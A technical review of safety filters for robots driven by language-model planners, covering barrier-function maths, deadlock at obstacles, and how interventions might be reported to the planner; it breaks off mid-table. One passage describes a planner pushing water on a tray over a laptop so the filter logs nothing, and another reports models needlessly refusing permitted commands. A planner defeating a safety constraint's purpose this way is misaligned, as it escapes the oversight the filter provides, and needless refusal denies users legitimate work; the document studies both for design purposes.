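# Reporting Safety-Filter Interventions to Language-Model Planners in Robots

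## The planner, the filter and what passes between them

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language often divide the work between components that run at very different speeds. A language-model planner is a language or vision-language model that chooses the robot's next subtask, waypoint or command. A conventional controller turns that choice into motion. A safety filter between the controller and the motors checks each proposed command and passes, blocks or changes it to keep a stated constraint satisfied. The constraint may come from physics, an industrial standard or a person's preference, such as keeping a rug clean.

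Control engineers designed safety filters to work beneath any controller. The standard equations produce a corrected command for the motors but no message to whatever proposed the original command. A language model can read such a message and change its plan, so designers must choose what to tell the planner and what the planner should do with it.

### One instruction, from words to motors

For example, someone might tell a home robot with one arm and a wheeled base, "Put my water by the lamp." The cup of water is at the left end of a long dining table, the lamp is at the right end, and an open laptop is between them. The planner returns three steps: pick up the cup, carry it to the lamp, and set it down.

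A robot cannot act on a planner's sentences until they are converted into goals and movements. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system run on two mobile robots does this. A parser looks up where the named object is and turns the planner's sentence into a goal, such as a position and heading for the base. It breaks "pick the can" into four movements: align the gripper, reach, close, and lift. A second language model writes safety constraints as sentences, and a second parser turns them into mathematical constraints for the controller. Some constraints are fixed, such as the outline of a table, and others move with a person.

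For the carrying step, the controller compares the hand's position with the goal and proposes a velocity straight towards the lamp, which would take the hand over the keyboard. This is the nominal command, before the filter acts. An intervention occurs when the filter changes it, so that the executed command differs from the nominal one.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for this hazard. Their language model takes as input the names of the object in the gripper and the objects in the scene. For a cup of water and a laptop, it returns three restrictions: do not move above the laptop, take care near it, and do not tilt the cup. A dry sponge may pass over the laptop. In trials with a real arm, a laptop, some books and a cup of water, people steering the arm by hand broke some constraint in 59% of time steps without a filter, in 42%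 with a filter that covered only ordinary constraints such as collisions, and in none with the full filter. The commands came from people in these trials and from learned motion policies in others, so the results show that the filter works on hardware, but not how a language-model planner would respond to its corrections.

### Seconds above, milliseconds below

Brunke and colleagues ran their filter 45 times a second, but planners are far slower. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) timed language models that issued commands to a humanoid robot through software tools, mostly in text-only sessions with made-up sensor readings. With the full conversation history in the prompt, the median time per operator command was 4.4 seconds for GPT-4o-mini, 4.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small model on a local graphics card took 1.3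 seconds. None of these models is current, but *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) still reports that general-purpose models take seconds per decision, while slips and contacts happen in milliseconds.

At these rates, a filter like the one for the laptop runs some 200 to 265 checks while a cloud planner handles one command. A hand moving at 0.4 metres per second could travel about two metres in that time, enough to cross the whole table, so the planner is too slow to take part in the correction. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that deterministic monitors on board the robot should enforce time-critical rules, and that the language model should only make decisions at the pace of conversation. The delay also means that the cup, the laptop or the person may have moved by the time the planner responds to a report with a new step.

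### How a motion filter picks the closest safe command

A motion filter acts on continuous commands such as velocities. One widely used form rests on a control barrier function. Write x for the robot's state (here, the position of the hand seen from above), u for the command (the hand's velocity) and x' for the rate at which the state changes. The robot's dynamics are then

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where f(x) is the motion that happens with no command, such as coasting or falling, and g(x) describes how the command moves the state. A function h assigns a number to every state: positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge, negative outside. The safe set is therefore every x with h(x) ≥ 0. For the laptop, h can be the squared distance from the hand to the laptop's centre, minus the squared radius of a keep-out circle around it.

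Satisfying the constraint at this instant is too weak a test. As Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, explain, some states satisfy it and yet leave no way to avoid breaking it later; a heavy arm already swinging fast towards the keyboard is one. What the filter needs is forward invariance, the property that a motion starting in the safe set stays there. It gets this by limiting how fast h may fall:

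L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the total rate of change of h. Its first term, L_f h, is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and gives the change that occurs with no command. L_g h is the gradient multiplied by g, a row of numbers that gives the effect of each component of the command on h. The constant α is positive and sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. Far from the laptop h is large and may drop fast; on the edge h is zero and may not drop at all. If every state in the safe set has some command that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function. (Many authors replace the constant α with an increasing function of h. Brunke and colleagues express "take care" by choosing a flatter one, so that the hand approaches more slowly.)

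Many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the nominal command by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared cost and linear constraints:

minimise ½|u − u_nom|² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α h(x)

With a single constraint no solver is necessary. Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Smooth Safety Filters via the Implicit Function Theorem*, give the answer in closed form:

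u* = u_nom + λ(L_g h)^T

λ = max(0, −(L_f h + L_g h·u_nom + α h)/|L_g h|²)

Here u_nom is the nominal command and u* is the command the robot executes. The superscript T turns the row L_g h into a column, the direction in which changing the command raises h fastest. λ sets how far the filter pushes the command in that direction, and |L_g h|² is the squared length of the row.

The expression in the formula's inner brackets is the margin by which the nominal command meets the condition. If the margin is zero or more, λ is zero and the filter passes the command unchanged. If it is negative, the smallest correction is along (L_g h)^T, because a perpendicular change would move the command further from the nominal one without raising h. Each unit of λ raises the left side of the condition by |L_g h|², so dividing the shortfall by that number gives the λ needed to meet the condition exactly. Where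 L_g h is zero, the command has no effect on h, and λ is defined as zero.

Suppose that, in the dining-table example, the keep-out circle has a radius of 0.3 metres, α is 1 per second, and the controller proposes moving the hand at 0.4 metres per second straight at the laptop's centre. The hand moves only when commanded, so L_f h is zero.

- One metre from the centre, h is 0.91 and the nominal command would lower it at 0.8 per second. The limit is 0.91, so the filter passes the command.
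- At 0.9 metres the two rates are equal, and from there inwards the filter intervenes.
- At 0.5 metres h is 0.16, while the nominal command would lower it at 0.4 per second. The shortfall is 0.24, |L_g h|² is 1, and λ is 0.24. The hand slows to 0.16 metres per second.
- At 0.4 metres it may do no more than about 0.09.

The hand moves slowly towards the circle and never crosses it. The filter corrects motion only along the line to the laptop. If the nominal command at 0.5 metres had also included a sideways velocity of 0.1 metres per second, the filter would have left that component unchanged, and the hand would have started to move around the laptop.

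Without the sideways part, the cup stays off the laptop but never reaches the lamp. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) states that a controller guaranteed to reach its goal on its own can lose that guarantee once a filter modifies its commands. A robot that stays safe but makes no further progress towards its goal is in deadlock.

A working arm must satisfy many constraints at once, imposed by the laptop, other obstacles, its own links and its joint limits. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the states then divide into regions according to which constraints are active, that is, met with nothing to spare, and that each region has its own closed-form solution. The aim is speed and reliability, because a general-purpose solver may not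 return an answer before the next command is due. The method is also useful for reporting because each constraint has its own λ, which is positive only if the constraint is active. Computing the corrected velocity therefore also identifies the laptop as the cause, but whether the filter reports this depends on how the software is designed.

### Reachability, prediction and rule monitors

A reachability filter represents the safe set differently. It uses the dynamics and a set of forbidden states to compute every state from which even the robot's best control cannot keep it out of the forbidden set under the worst disturbance. Outside this region, the filter passes the nominal command. At the region's edge, a safety controller takes over completely. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to household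 cases, such as an expensive rug and a workout mat, which a person points out in words while the robot is driving. In its simulated living room, the wording "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the true size, and "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size. With the second wording, the filter would block most of the room, and nothing visible to the planner would explain why.

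Reachability computations grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A predictive filter avoids computing reachability in advance by planning a short backup motion at each step. In the laptop case, it would check whether the hand could still stop or turn away in time after moving at the proposed velocity, and pass the command if so. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a mobile robot that runs such a filter at every control step, while the language model that translates spoken constraints runs separately, whenever a new instruction arrives. One version of the filter switches to the backup motion when the nominal command looks unsafe, and the other searches for the nearest safe alternative. Both test a limited number of randomly sampled motions over a short horizon, so Feng and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and rely partly on a slow robot's ability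 to brake.

A filter can also be trained to accept the constraint itself as a sentence. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) kept a robot arm away from the object named in the sentence but let the arm touch a harmless object nearby.

A rule monitor works on discrete steps instead, such as "pick up the cup" or a call to a software tool, and usually checks them against written or logical rules. Suppose the household rule is that the robot must not carry water across the table until someone or something has cleared the laptop away. Whether the carrying step is acceptable depends on what happened earlier, so the monitor needs memory. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", can express the rule as

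(not carry) until cleared

where the "until" is the weak kind, satisfied also if the robot simply never carries the water. Software can translate a formula like this into an automaton, a small machine with a finite number of states. This one has two working states, "laptop on table" and "table clear". The event "cleared" moves it from one to the other. In the state "laptop on table" the step "carry" leads to an error state that no later event can repair, so the monitor blocks the step before it starts.

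Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, construct a monitor of this kind automatically from temporal-logic rules for a simulated four-legged robot, with rules such as no galloping on steep slopes. Theirs also replaces an unsafe action with a safe one; the literature often calls such a component a shield. It took about 0.1 milliseconds out of a control period of 20. (They also give under 4 milliseconds for the language model that translates commands, which is hard to square with the seconds that Bajrami and colleagues measured.)

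### What the planner receives

With any filter, the designer decides how much to tell the planner about an intervention. The options for the cup and the laptop are as follows.

| Level of report | What the planner receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing (silent filtering) | No message; a later camera image shows the cup short of the laptop |
| Unexplained failure | "Carry: failed" |
| Bare refusal | "Carry: refused, not executed" |
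| Reason | "Carry: refused, water would pass above the laptop" |
| Suggested action | The reason, plus "go round by the front edge of the table" |

A designer who adds a motion filter and changes nothing else gets silent filtering. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied its effects on a real arm controlled by vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to movements. The filter's corrections pushed the arm into positions that the training demonstrations had not covered, where the model's next actions became unreliable. The researchers trained the model on more varied demonstrations, without sending it any message about the filter, and raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 0% for the ordinary policies to as much as 90%. That remedy suits a model trained on movements, but a general-purpose language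 model that plans in words can also be told about the filter's interventions in text.

"Failed" alone could mean a slipped grip, a lost network connection or a laptop in the way, and each calls for a different next step. A refusal, even without a reason, at least rules out a hardware fault. Rodríguez and Sánchez add reasons by having a separate language model explain each correction to the planner. In their simulation, the planner repeated unsafe proposals 59% less often than without the explanations. Khan and colleagues go further, with a feedback module that suggests a correction after a failed step, but their examples are a misaligned grasp and an obstructed take-off, not a velocity that the barrier function has changed.

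That difference makes a motion filter's interventions harder to report. A rule monitor blocks one step at one moment, but a motion filter may alter a hundred velocities during a single carrying step. Nearly all of those changes are harmless, so somebody has to decide which are worth reporting.

A report can also be wrong, because the constraint behind it may be mistaken. The better of Brunke and colleagues' prompting methods found 99% of the constraints in a known set, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. A bare refusal gives no way to tell a mistaken constraint from a sound one. If the report includes a reason, such as "water would pass above the laptop", the planner or the person at the table can check it against the scene.

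### How the planner can respond

The planner may send the same step again, which makes sense if the obstacle is temporary. In the hardware trial of Khan and colleagues, an arm drew back as a person approached, then picked up its can afterwards. Retrying does not help if the obstacle is a laptop that nobody is going to move.

The planner may turn to compliant replanning, which means making a new plan that satisfies both the constraint and its purpose. For example, the robot could carry the cup along the front edge of the table, well away from the keyboard. It could also put the laptop on a shelf first and then carry the cup straight across. This is recovery, which means completing the refused step once its missing condition has been met.

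The planner may abandon the task and say so, which is right only if no safe route exists. Bajrami and colleagues found unnecessary refusals in models that had the rules in their prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused to move near a person when the rule allowed movement at 30% of full speed. In four of five sessions with full history, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands for up to eight turns after a disconnected camera had come back. A report left in the planner's context can likewise block the task long after the laptop is gone.

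The remaining response is a workaround, a new plan that avoids triggering the filter but defeats the purpose of its constraint. Brunke and colleagues constrain the position of the robot's hand. A planner could set the cup on a long tray and push the tray across the table, so that the water passes over the keyboard while the hand stays outside the forbidden region. The filter would record no intervention for either this plan or the careful route along the front edge, so a test would have to track the water as well as the hand to tell them apart.

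## How a robot gets stuck when the planner does not know about the filter

A robot can stop permanently in front of an obstacle it could easily go around, such as a single wall, even when every component works as designed. Under silent filtering, the step never finishes, even though the planner has set a reachable goal, the controller would reach it on an empty floor, and the filter has made no error.

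### A wall across the path

In this example, x and y are a small robot's coordinates on the floor in metres, and the robot moves at exactly the velocity u that leaves the filter. A thin wall stands at x = −1 and runs from y = −2 to y = 2. The robot starts to the left of the wall, and the goal is on the other side at (3, 0). The nominal command is the goal minus the position:

u_nom = (3 − x, −y)

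This controller heads straight for the goal, slows down on the way in, and gets there from anywhere if the floor is clear.

In front of the wall, the filter uses h = −1 − x, the distance still left, and an α of 1 per second. The barrier condition then limits only the x-component of the velocity:

u_x ≤ −1 − x

The filter lets the robot approach the wall at up to half a metre per second when it is half a metre away, and not at all once it touches the wall. At (−1, 0) the nominal command is (4, 0), which has no sideways part, so the filtered command is (0, 0). The robot stays where it is, so the controller computes the same command and the filter cancels it again. Control theorists call a state other than the goal where the filtered robot comes to rest an undesired equilibrium.

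A nudge does not free the robot. Write d for its distance from the wall. Anywhere in front of the wall the nominal command is (4 + d, −y), and the filter cuts the first component to d, so

d' = −d and y' = −y

Both numbers shrink towards zero. After three seconds, a robot that starts at (−3, 1) is within ten centimetres of the wall and within five centimetres of the wall's midline. If somebody then pushes the robot along the wall to (−1, 1.9), just short of the wall's end, the nominal command has a sideways component of −1.9 and the robot slides back to the middle.

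Repeating the goal cannot help either, because the nominal command depends only on the goal and the position, and neither has changed. Small variations also fail. Doubling the speed turns the nominal command into (8, 0), which the filter also cuts to zero. Moving the goal to (3, 1) only moves the resting point to (−1, 1). A larger α lets the robot approach the wall faster, but it stops in the same place.

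A waypoint at (−1.5, 3) does free the robot. From (−1, 0), the nominal command towards that waypoint is (−0.5, 3), which points away from the wall, and the filter passes it unchanged the whole way. From the waypoint, the straight line to the original goal crosses x = −1 at about y = 2.67, well clear of the wall's end. Choosing this waypoint takes little planning, but the planner has to know that something is in the way and roughly how far it extends. A camera image might show this for a real wall, but not for a keep-out zone that exists only in the filter's software.

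### Why a round obstacle rarely traps the robot

Now replace the wall with a disc of radius 1 metre centred at (0, 0). Its leftmost point is again (−1, 0), the nominal command there is again (4, 0), and the filter again cuts it to zero. This resting point is unstable, however. Suppose the robot touches the rim at an angle θ from that point, measured at the disc's centre. The filter removes the part of the nominal command that points into the disc. The part along the rim remains, and it comes to 3 sin θ metres per second, directed away from the resting point. On a disc of radius 1 this means

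θ' = 3 sin θ

so a small angle grows about twentyfold each second. A robot that meets the rim one centimetre off the midline slides round and leaves the disc in just under two seconds. Only a robot that starts exactly on the midline, to the left of the disc, comes to rest, and in practice a little sensor noise would dislodge it.

The two obstacles differ in how the distance to the goal changes along their surfaces. On the near face of the wall, (−1, 0) is the point closest to the goal, so sliding either way takes the robot farther from the goal, and the controller brings it back. On the disc, the same point is the point on the rim farthest from the goal, so sliding either way brings the robot closer. For this simple controller, a resting point is a trap (it attracts nearby states) if it is a local minimum of the distance to the goal along the obstacle's surface. Flat faces and dents can have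 such minima.

The hand is therefore unlikely to get stuck at the keep-out circle around the laptop on the dining table, since it would stop there only if it approached exactly along the line through the laptop's centre. A rectangle fitted to the laptop's edges would free some table space, but its flat sides could block the cup indefinitely.

### Where resting points can occur

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, worked out the general conditions. They assume a nominal controller that reaches the goal from every start when no filter is present, a goal inside the safe set, and a barrier condition that some command can always meet with room to spare. Write v for the rate at which the state changes under the nominal command. With the same filter as before, the robot rests away from the goal exactly where

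h = 0 and v = −λ g(L_g h)^T, with λ > 0

The first equation holds because an active filter meets its condition with equality, so h changes at the rate −αh. When the robot is at rest, h does not change, so it must be zero. These resting points therefore lie only on the edge of the safe set. The second equation means that the nominal motion points directly against the filter's correction, and the two cancel. For the wall, v is (4, 0) and λ is 4.

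Neither equation contains α, and Mestres and colleagues show that describing the same safe set with a different h does not move the resting points. Their positions depend on the obstacle's shape, the robot's dynamics and the nominal controller, so retuning the filter will not fix a robot that gets stuck at a wall.

For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues also count the resting points. Apart from borderline cases, each is either a trap or a saddle, which attracts states along a single curve and repels the rest. Around one bounded obstacle, there is always one more saddle than there are traps. The disc, for example, has one saddle and no trap. The wall, with its ends slightly rounded, has a trap in the middle of the face and a saddle near each end, where the robot could slide either way. If the safe set is bounded and in one piece, as for a robot inside a room, there are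 as many saddles as traps, and there may be none of either.

Earlier work on robot navigation proved that no continuous controller can both avoid a bounded obstacle and reach the goal from every safe starting point. The best a designer can do is leave a single saddle point where the robot gets stuck, with almost no starting points leading to it.

Whether the robot gets trapped depends partly on the nominal controller. One example in the study is a round room with no obstacles, a radius of about 3.2 metres and its centre at (0, 2). The goal is at (0, 0), and the controller approaches it along a curve. At (3, 3), a point on the wall, the controller commands (9, 3), which leads away from the goal and directly into the wall. The filter cancels the command, which makes the point a trap. For disc-shaped obstacles, Mestres and colleagues prove that two linear controllers with identical eigenvalues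 (the usual summary of how fast a controller converges) can produce different results, one a trap and the other only a saddle. Changing the controller therefore sometimes removes the trap, but not always. A peanut-shaped obstacle with its dent on the far side from the goal traps the robot for all positive values of the two gains they consider. In another example, with a half-ring obstacle and a system that has only one command, every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal leaves a trap.

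A robot gets stuck more easily where several constraints meet, as they do in many places on a cluttered table. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) extends the equations to points where the edges of several safe sets meet. The robot rests at such a point if some combination of the filter's corrections, each with a weight of zero or more, cancels the nominal motion. Suppose a second wall along y = 1 meets the first at a right angle. A single flat wall stops only a command that points straight at it, but in this corner the filter cancels any command whose direction lies between straight at one wall and straight at the other, which is a quarter of all directions.

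The filtered robot can also fail to arrive without ever standing still. Mestres and colleagues describe two ways.

The robot may drift away from its goal without limit. For example, a cart's command might set its acceleration, with a contrived rule that its velocity must be at least its position minus 1. Once the cart passes position 1, any controller that obeys the rule must drive it outwards ever faster, away from a goal at zero. Every linear system with fewer independent commands than state variables has some constraint with this effect. This unlimited drift cannot happen if the edge of the safe set is bounded and α is a large enough constant for the region where the robot starts.

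The robot may instead circle forever. This cannot happen with two state variables, a large enough constant α and a finite number of separate obstacles, because every bounded motion then ends at the goal or at another resting point. It can happen with three state variables, as in the study's example of a ball-shaped obstacle of radius 1 in a flow that spirals towards the goal. There, the filtered state moves around a circle of radius 0.92 on the ball's surface once every 6.3 seconds, for every choice of h and α. Software that detects deadlock by waiting for the velocity to reach zero would miss this case.

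These theorems apply to known dynamics and exact filters. They do not establish how often a household or factory robot gets stuck, which depends on the shapes of the obstacles it encounters and on how often the planner changes its goal.

### Corrections that lead a learned policy astray

The wall stops even a controller that gives a sensible command at every position. A policy learned from demonstrations can also fail because the filter's corrections take the robot into situations that the policy's training data did not cover, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. The policy's next movement is then less reliable, so the filter may have to correct that too.

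Huang and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effects of the filter and the training data. A Franka arm had to put a sponge into a basket or push a drawer shut, with an obstacle across the shortest path in every run. The barrier function measured the separation between an ellipsoid around the gripper and one around the obstacle. Two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, each learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations of a task plus 150 more, and only the type of the additional demonstrations varied. Ordinary demonstrations included obstacles that did not block the route. "Diverse" ones followed curved or offset routes with no obstacle in the way. "Multimodal" ones went over, left of or right of an obstacle that did block the route. Each figure below is the share of 20 runs that finished the task without a collision.

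| Training data and filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Diverse, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Multimodal, with filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

Without a filter, every run hit the obstacle, though many went on to finish the task. Counting those runs as finished, π0.5 completed 30% of sponge runs and 45% of drawer runs without the filter, and only 5% of each with it. GR00T N1.5's completion rate fell less, from 70% to 40% on the drawer, and did not fall on the sponge (35% without the filter, 40% with it). The filter's effect on completion therefore depends a good deal on the policy. Each rate comes from 20 runs, so a gap of ten points is two runs, and the ranking of the two InteR-VLA datasets (diverse and multimodal) is uncertain.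 However, their advantage over ordinary data is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With the size of the dataset held constant, success on the sponge task rose as the demonstrations included more ways around the obstacle. With only 50 additional demonstrations, the two InteR-VLA datasets still gave success rates of 60% and 50%, compared with 5% for ordinary data. Some of the skill carried over between tasks. π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs after training on 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations and 100 multimodal sponge demonstrations. The filter was still necessary after training. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, the share of collision-free runs on the sponge task fell from 100% to 80% with diverse data and 65% with multimodal data, and to 50% and 35% with unfamiliar obstacles.

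A short calculation motivates the method. Let p_0 be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, p_ν that in the new ones, and p_S that of the states the robot visits with the filter running. If a fraction β of the data is new, the training distribution is (1 − β)p_0 + βp_ν. Write TV for total variation distance, the integral of the absolute difference between two distributions. The triangle inequality gives

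TV(training, p_S) ≤ (1 − β)TV(p_0, p_S) + βTV(p_ν, p_S)

So if the new demonstrations are closer to the filtered states than the old ones are, adding them brings the training data closer to those states. The argument treats p_S as fixed, although retraining the policy changes which states the filter leads it into. It also does not prove that a closer match brings success, so the main evidence for the method is its measured success rates.

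Another way to protect a learned policy is to have the filter only brake the arm along the policy's planned path. The arm then stays in familiar states, but it cannot get past an obstacle on that path, as Huang and colleagues point out, which leads to the same deadlock as at the wall.

### Replanning without a reason

A planner that replans after every intervention should do better than a fixed controller. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests this in simulation, although its planner is a search algorithm and not a language model. The planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze that also contains a randomly placed block. It samples 300 candidate action sequences and predicts their outcomes with a world model, a network trained to forecast what follows each action. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes and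 the planner plans again from there, without any information about why the ball braked.

The filters differ in the information they use. One uses the true positions from the simulator. The others use a latent, the short list of numbers into which a network compresses the camera images and the ball's motion. The latent may be the planner's own, one trained jointly for prediction and safety, or one from a separate network trained only on safety labels. Mootz and colleagues set every threshold so that a new hazardous action would have about a 2% chance of passing. In 109 of the 150 episodes, the ball and the goal were on the same side of the block, so the ball could reach it. Those episodes ended as follows:

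| Information the filter uses | Reached goal | Stopped short | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| True positions | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Planner's own latent | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| Separate safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% |

Even with the true positions, the filter mostly turned collisions into stops. The collision rate fell by 24 points but the arrival rate rose by only two, so plain replanning after a brake did little to help the robot finish its task.

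The results for the planner's own latent and the jointly trained one also arose because their filters refused many safe actions. A filter cannot distinguish two situations that the latent represents in the same way. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues sorted the recorded actions into cells, each containing similar latents and similar actions, and defined the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of the safe actions to refuse every recorded hazard. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's own latent, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate one. The actual filters could make finer distinctions within a cell, and they refused 30%, 32% and 16% of safe actions respectively.

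The researchers also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was hazardous in one and safe in the other. In every pair, both scenes fell into the same cell of the planner's latent. The block was visible in the images, but the network had discarded it. The planner therefore rates a route through the block as highly after the brake as before it.

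A language-model planner would probably notice a block in a camera image, so these percentages do not apply to it. The study also does not separate the stops that a better route would have avoided from those caused by excessive caution. The filter with the true positions also used a learned classifier, and it refused about 26% of safe actions in recorded data. The distinction matters for any planner, because under silent filtering an intervention caused by a real obstacle looks the same as one caused by the filter's imprecision.

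### Remedies inside the filter

Control engineers have tried to fix the problem in the filter, because that is where the motion stops. Several methods use a control Lyapunov function, a number V that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and can always be reduced by suitable commands. A single quadratic program then searches for a command that lowers V and keeps the robot safe. If the two requirements conflict, the program relaxes the requirement to lower V and keeps the safety constraint.

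This combined program has its own resting points. According to Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, it can leave a robot stuck in the interior of the safe set, and it can create traps even for a robot that moves exactly as commanded past a round obstacle. Their modified program removes one type of boundary resting point and every interior one except the goal, but other boundary resting points can remain.

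In *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, Reis and Aguiar (2024) change the shape of V while the robot is moving, so that no trap remains. They guarantee this when V and h are quadratic and the system is either linear or a system without drift whose commands can move the state in every direction.

The wall shows why reshaping V can help and what it requires. Up to now the measure of progress has been the distance to the goal, whose lowest point on the face is (−1, 0). Suppose the controller instead descends

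V = ½(x − 3)² + 0.6(x − 3)y + ½y²

which is still zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. Along the face, the lowest point of this V is at y = 2.4, past the end of the wall. The robot slides upwards, clears the end in under two seconds and carries on to the goal. If the wall reached y = 3, however, the robot would stop at y = 2.4. The designer has to fit the tilt to the obstacle, so somebody has to know where the obstacle ends.

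Another proposal is to disturb the constraints slightly when the robot stops. Reis and Aguiar warn that this can push the robot out of the safe set if it is on the edge, and in a plain filter all the undesired resting points are on the edge. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar describe a method that maps awkwardly shaped obstacles onto moving balls, and another in which a neural network predicts how long the robot will be stuck and adjusts α while the robot is running. Adjusting α in a plain filter would not move the resting points.

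A more far-sighted filter would take account of future corrections. A series of corrections that are each as small as possible can still add up to a large total. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, measure that total as the sum over time of the squared difference between the executed and the nominal command. They train a network W to estimate the lowest total still achievable from each state. At each step, the filter then prefers commands for which

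W(next state) − W(current state) + cost of this correction ≤ η

where η is a small tolerance. If W were exact and η zero, only the best commands would pass this test. The filter may break it at a penalty, but it may never break the barrier condition, so a badly trained network can waste effort without making the robot unsafe.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the new filter on a simulated quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles. Over 100 starts, it cut the mean total correction by about half, from 200.5 with the standard filter to 101.3. Two more networks, trained from different random starting values, gave nearly the same reduction. A controller that optimised 15 steps ahead did somewhat better, at 83.8, but took 25 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.3 for the new filter. In the run they describe in detail, the standard filter passed the first command unchanged because the command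 was safe at that moment. The new filter turned the quadrotor slightly at once and avoided larger corrections later, and the smallest gap to an obstacle grew from 6 to 22 centimetres.

In principle this approach could get a robot past the wall. At (−1, 0) the squared correction adds 16 to the total every second the robot stays, so the total grows without limit, while the total for a detour is finite. The experiment does not test this, because every controller, including the standard filter, reached the goal from every start. The network also learned these totals for only one goal, one nominal controller and one arrangement of obstacles. A language-model planner may change the goal with every step, and each change alters the totals that the network has to estimate.

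Even with a perfect estimate, the filter would still treat the nominal command as what the robot ought to do. In the laptop example, it could find the detour that departs least from the straight line to the lamp. But the person asked for water within reach, and the robot might do that better by moving the laptop first, or by setting the cup down on the near side and asking. Those options depend on the instruction, which only the planner has, and the planner will consider them only if it learns that the laptop stopped the arm.

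## Reporting a motion filter's correction to the planner

Each correction at the wall is a pair of numbers such as (−4, 0), which is little use to a planner that chooses waypoints. The filter also makes about two hundred corrections in the time a cloud planner takes to answer once. Software between the filter and the planner has to recognise when the corrections together indicate a problem and describe that problem in a way that helps the planner choose a new route. The evidence on how to do this comes mostly from simulated mobile robots, with a few laboratory trials.

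### When to report

The size of a correction is easy to measure but is a poor trigger by itself. For the robot that starts at (−3, 1), two metres in front of the wall, the correction is 4 metres per second both at the start, when the robot is approaching its goal at a good speed, and after it gets stuck. A robot that starts on the rim of the round obstacle, one centimetre off the midline, gets corrections above 3.9 metres per second for its first second and then slides free without help.

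Low speed is a better sign if it lasts. The robot on the rim moves slower than 0.2 metres per second for only 0.6 seconds. The robot at the wall drops below that speed after 2.4 seconds and stays below it. Suppose the software sends a report once the filter has been active and the speed below 0.2 metres per second for two seconds, with the goal more than 0.4 metres away. It then sends no report for the robot on the rim, and sends one for the robot at the wall after 4.4 seconds, by which time the filter has made about 200 corrections.

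To catch a robot that circles an obstacle without stopping, the software can also check whether the robot has come any closer to its target over the last ten seconds or so. The target should be the current waypoint, not the final goal, because a good detour may first take the robot away from the goal. On the way round the wall, for example, the robot's distance from its goal first grows from 4 metres to 5.4.

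*FORMULA* (2026), a controller for robots moving in formation, combines several signals in one deadlock indicator:

E = sign(|J − L| + |v|) − sign(J)

J is the controller's current cost, L measures the violation of the barrier condition, and v is the forward speed. A negative E is supposed to mean that safety penalties dominate while the robot barely moves. The controller then shifts the robots' reference positions. As printed, E is negative only if v is exactly zero and J exactly equals L, so a working version needs tolerances.

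Infeasibility, where no command satisfies every constraint, is a different and more urgent event. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) handles it in the trajectory planner of a robot that balances on a ball. The planner keeps the robot outside a safety radius around each obstacle's predicted position, and the radius grows the further ahead it predicts. This growth alone can make the constraints impossible to satisfy, even if the robot is not moving towards anything. The planner therefore adds a slack to each constraint, a non-negative number that sets how far the constraint may be violated, and heavily penalises its use. A slack above zero means that the original constraints could not all be satisfied. The wall never causes this, because standing still always satisfies its constraint. The two events need different messages because a stuck robot is safe and needs another route, while a robot whose constraint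 has been relaxed may need to back off before a new route is considered.

The language model can also detect deadlocks itself. In *LLMDR* (2025), a model reads a window of positions from a multi-robot pathfinding simulation and classifies each robot as deadlocked or free. Each check requires a model call, and positions alone do not show whether a filter or a flat battery stopped the robot.

### What the message should contain

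When the report on the wall is due, the robot is at (−1.02, 0.01), and the filter has cut the nominal command from (4.02, −0.01) to (0.02, −0.01). A useful message could contain the following.

| Field | Value at the wall | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Step and outcome | "Go to (3, 0)": stopped by the safety filter | Command log |
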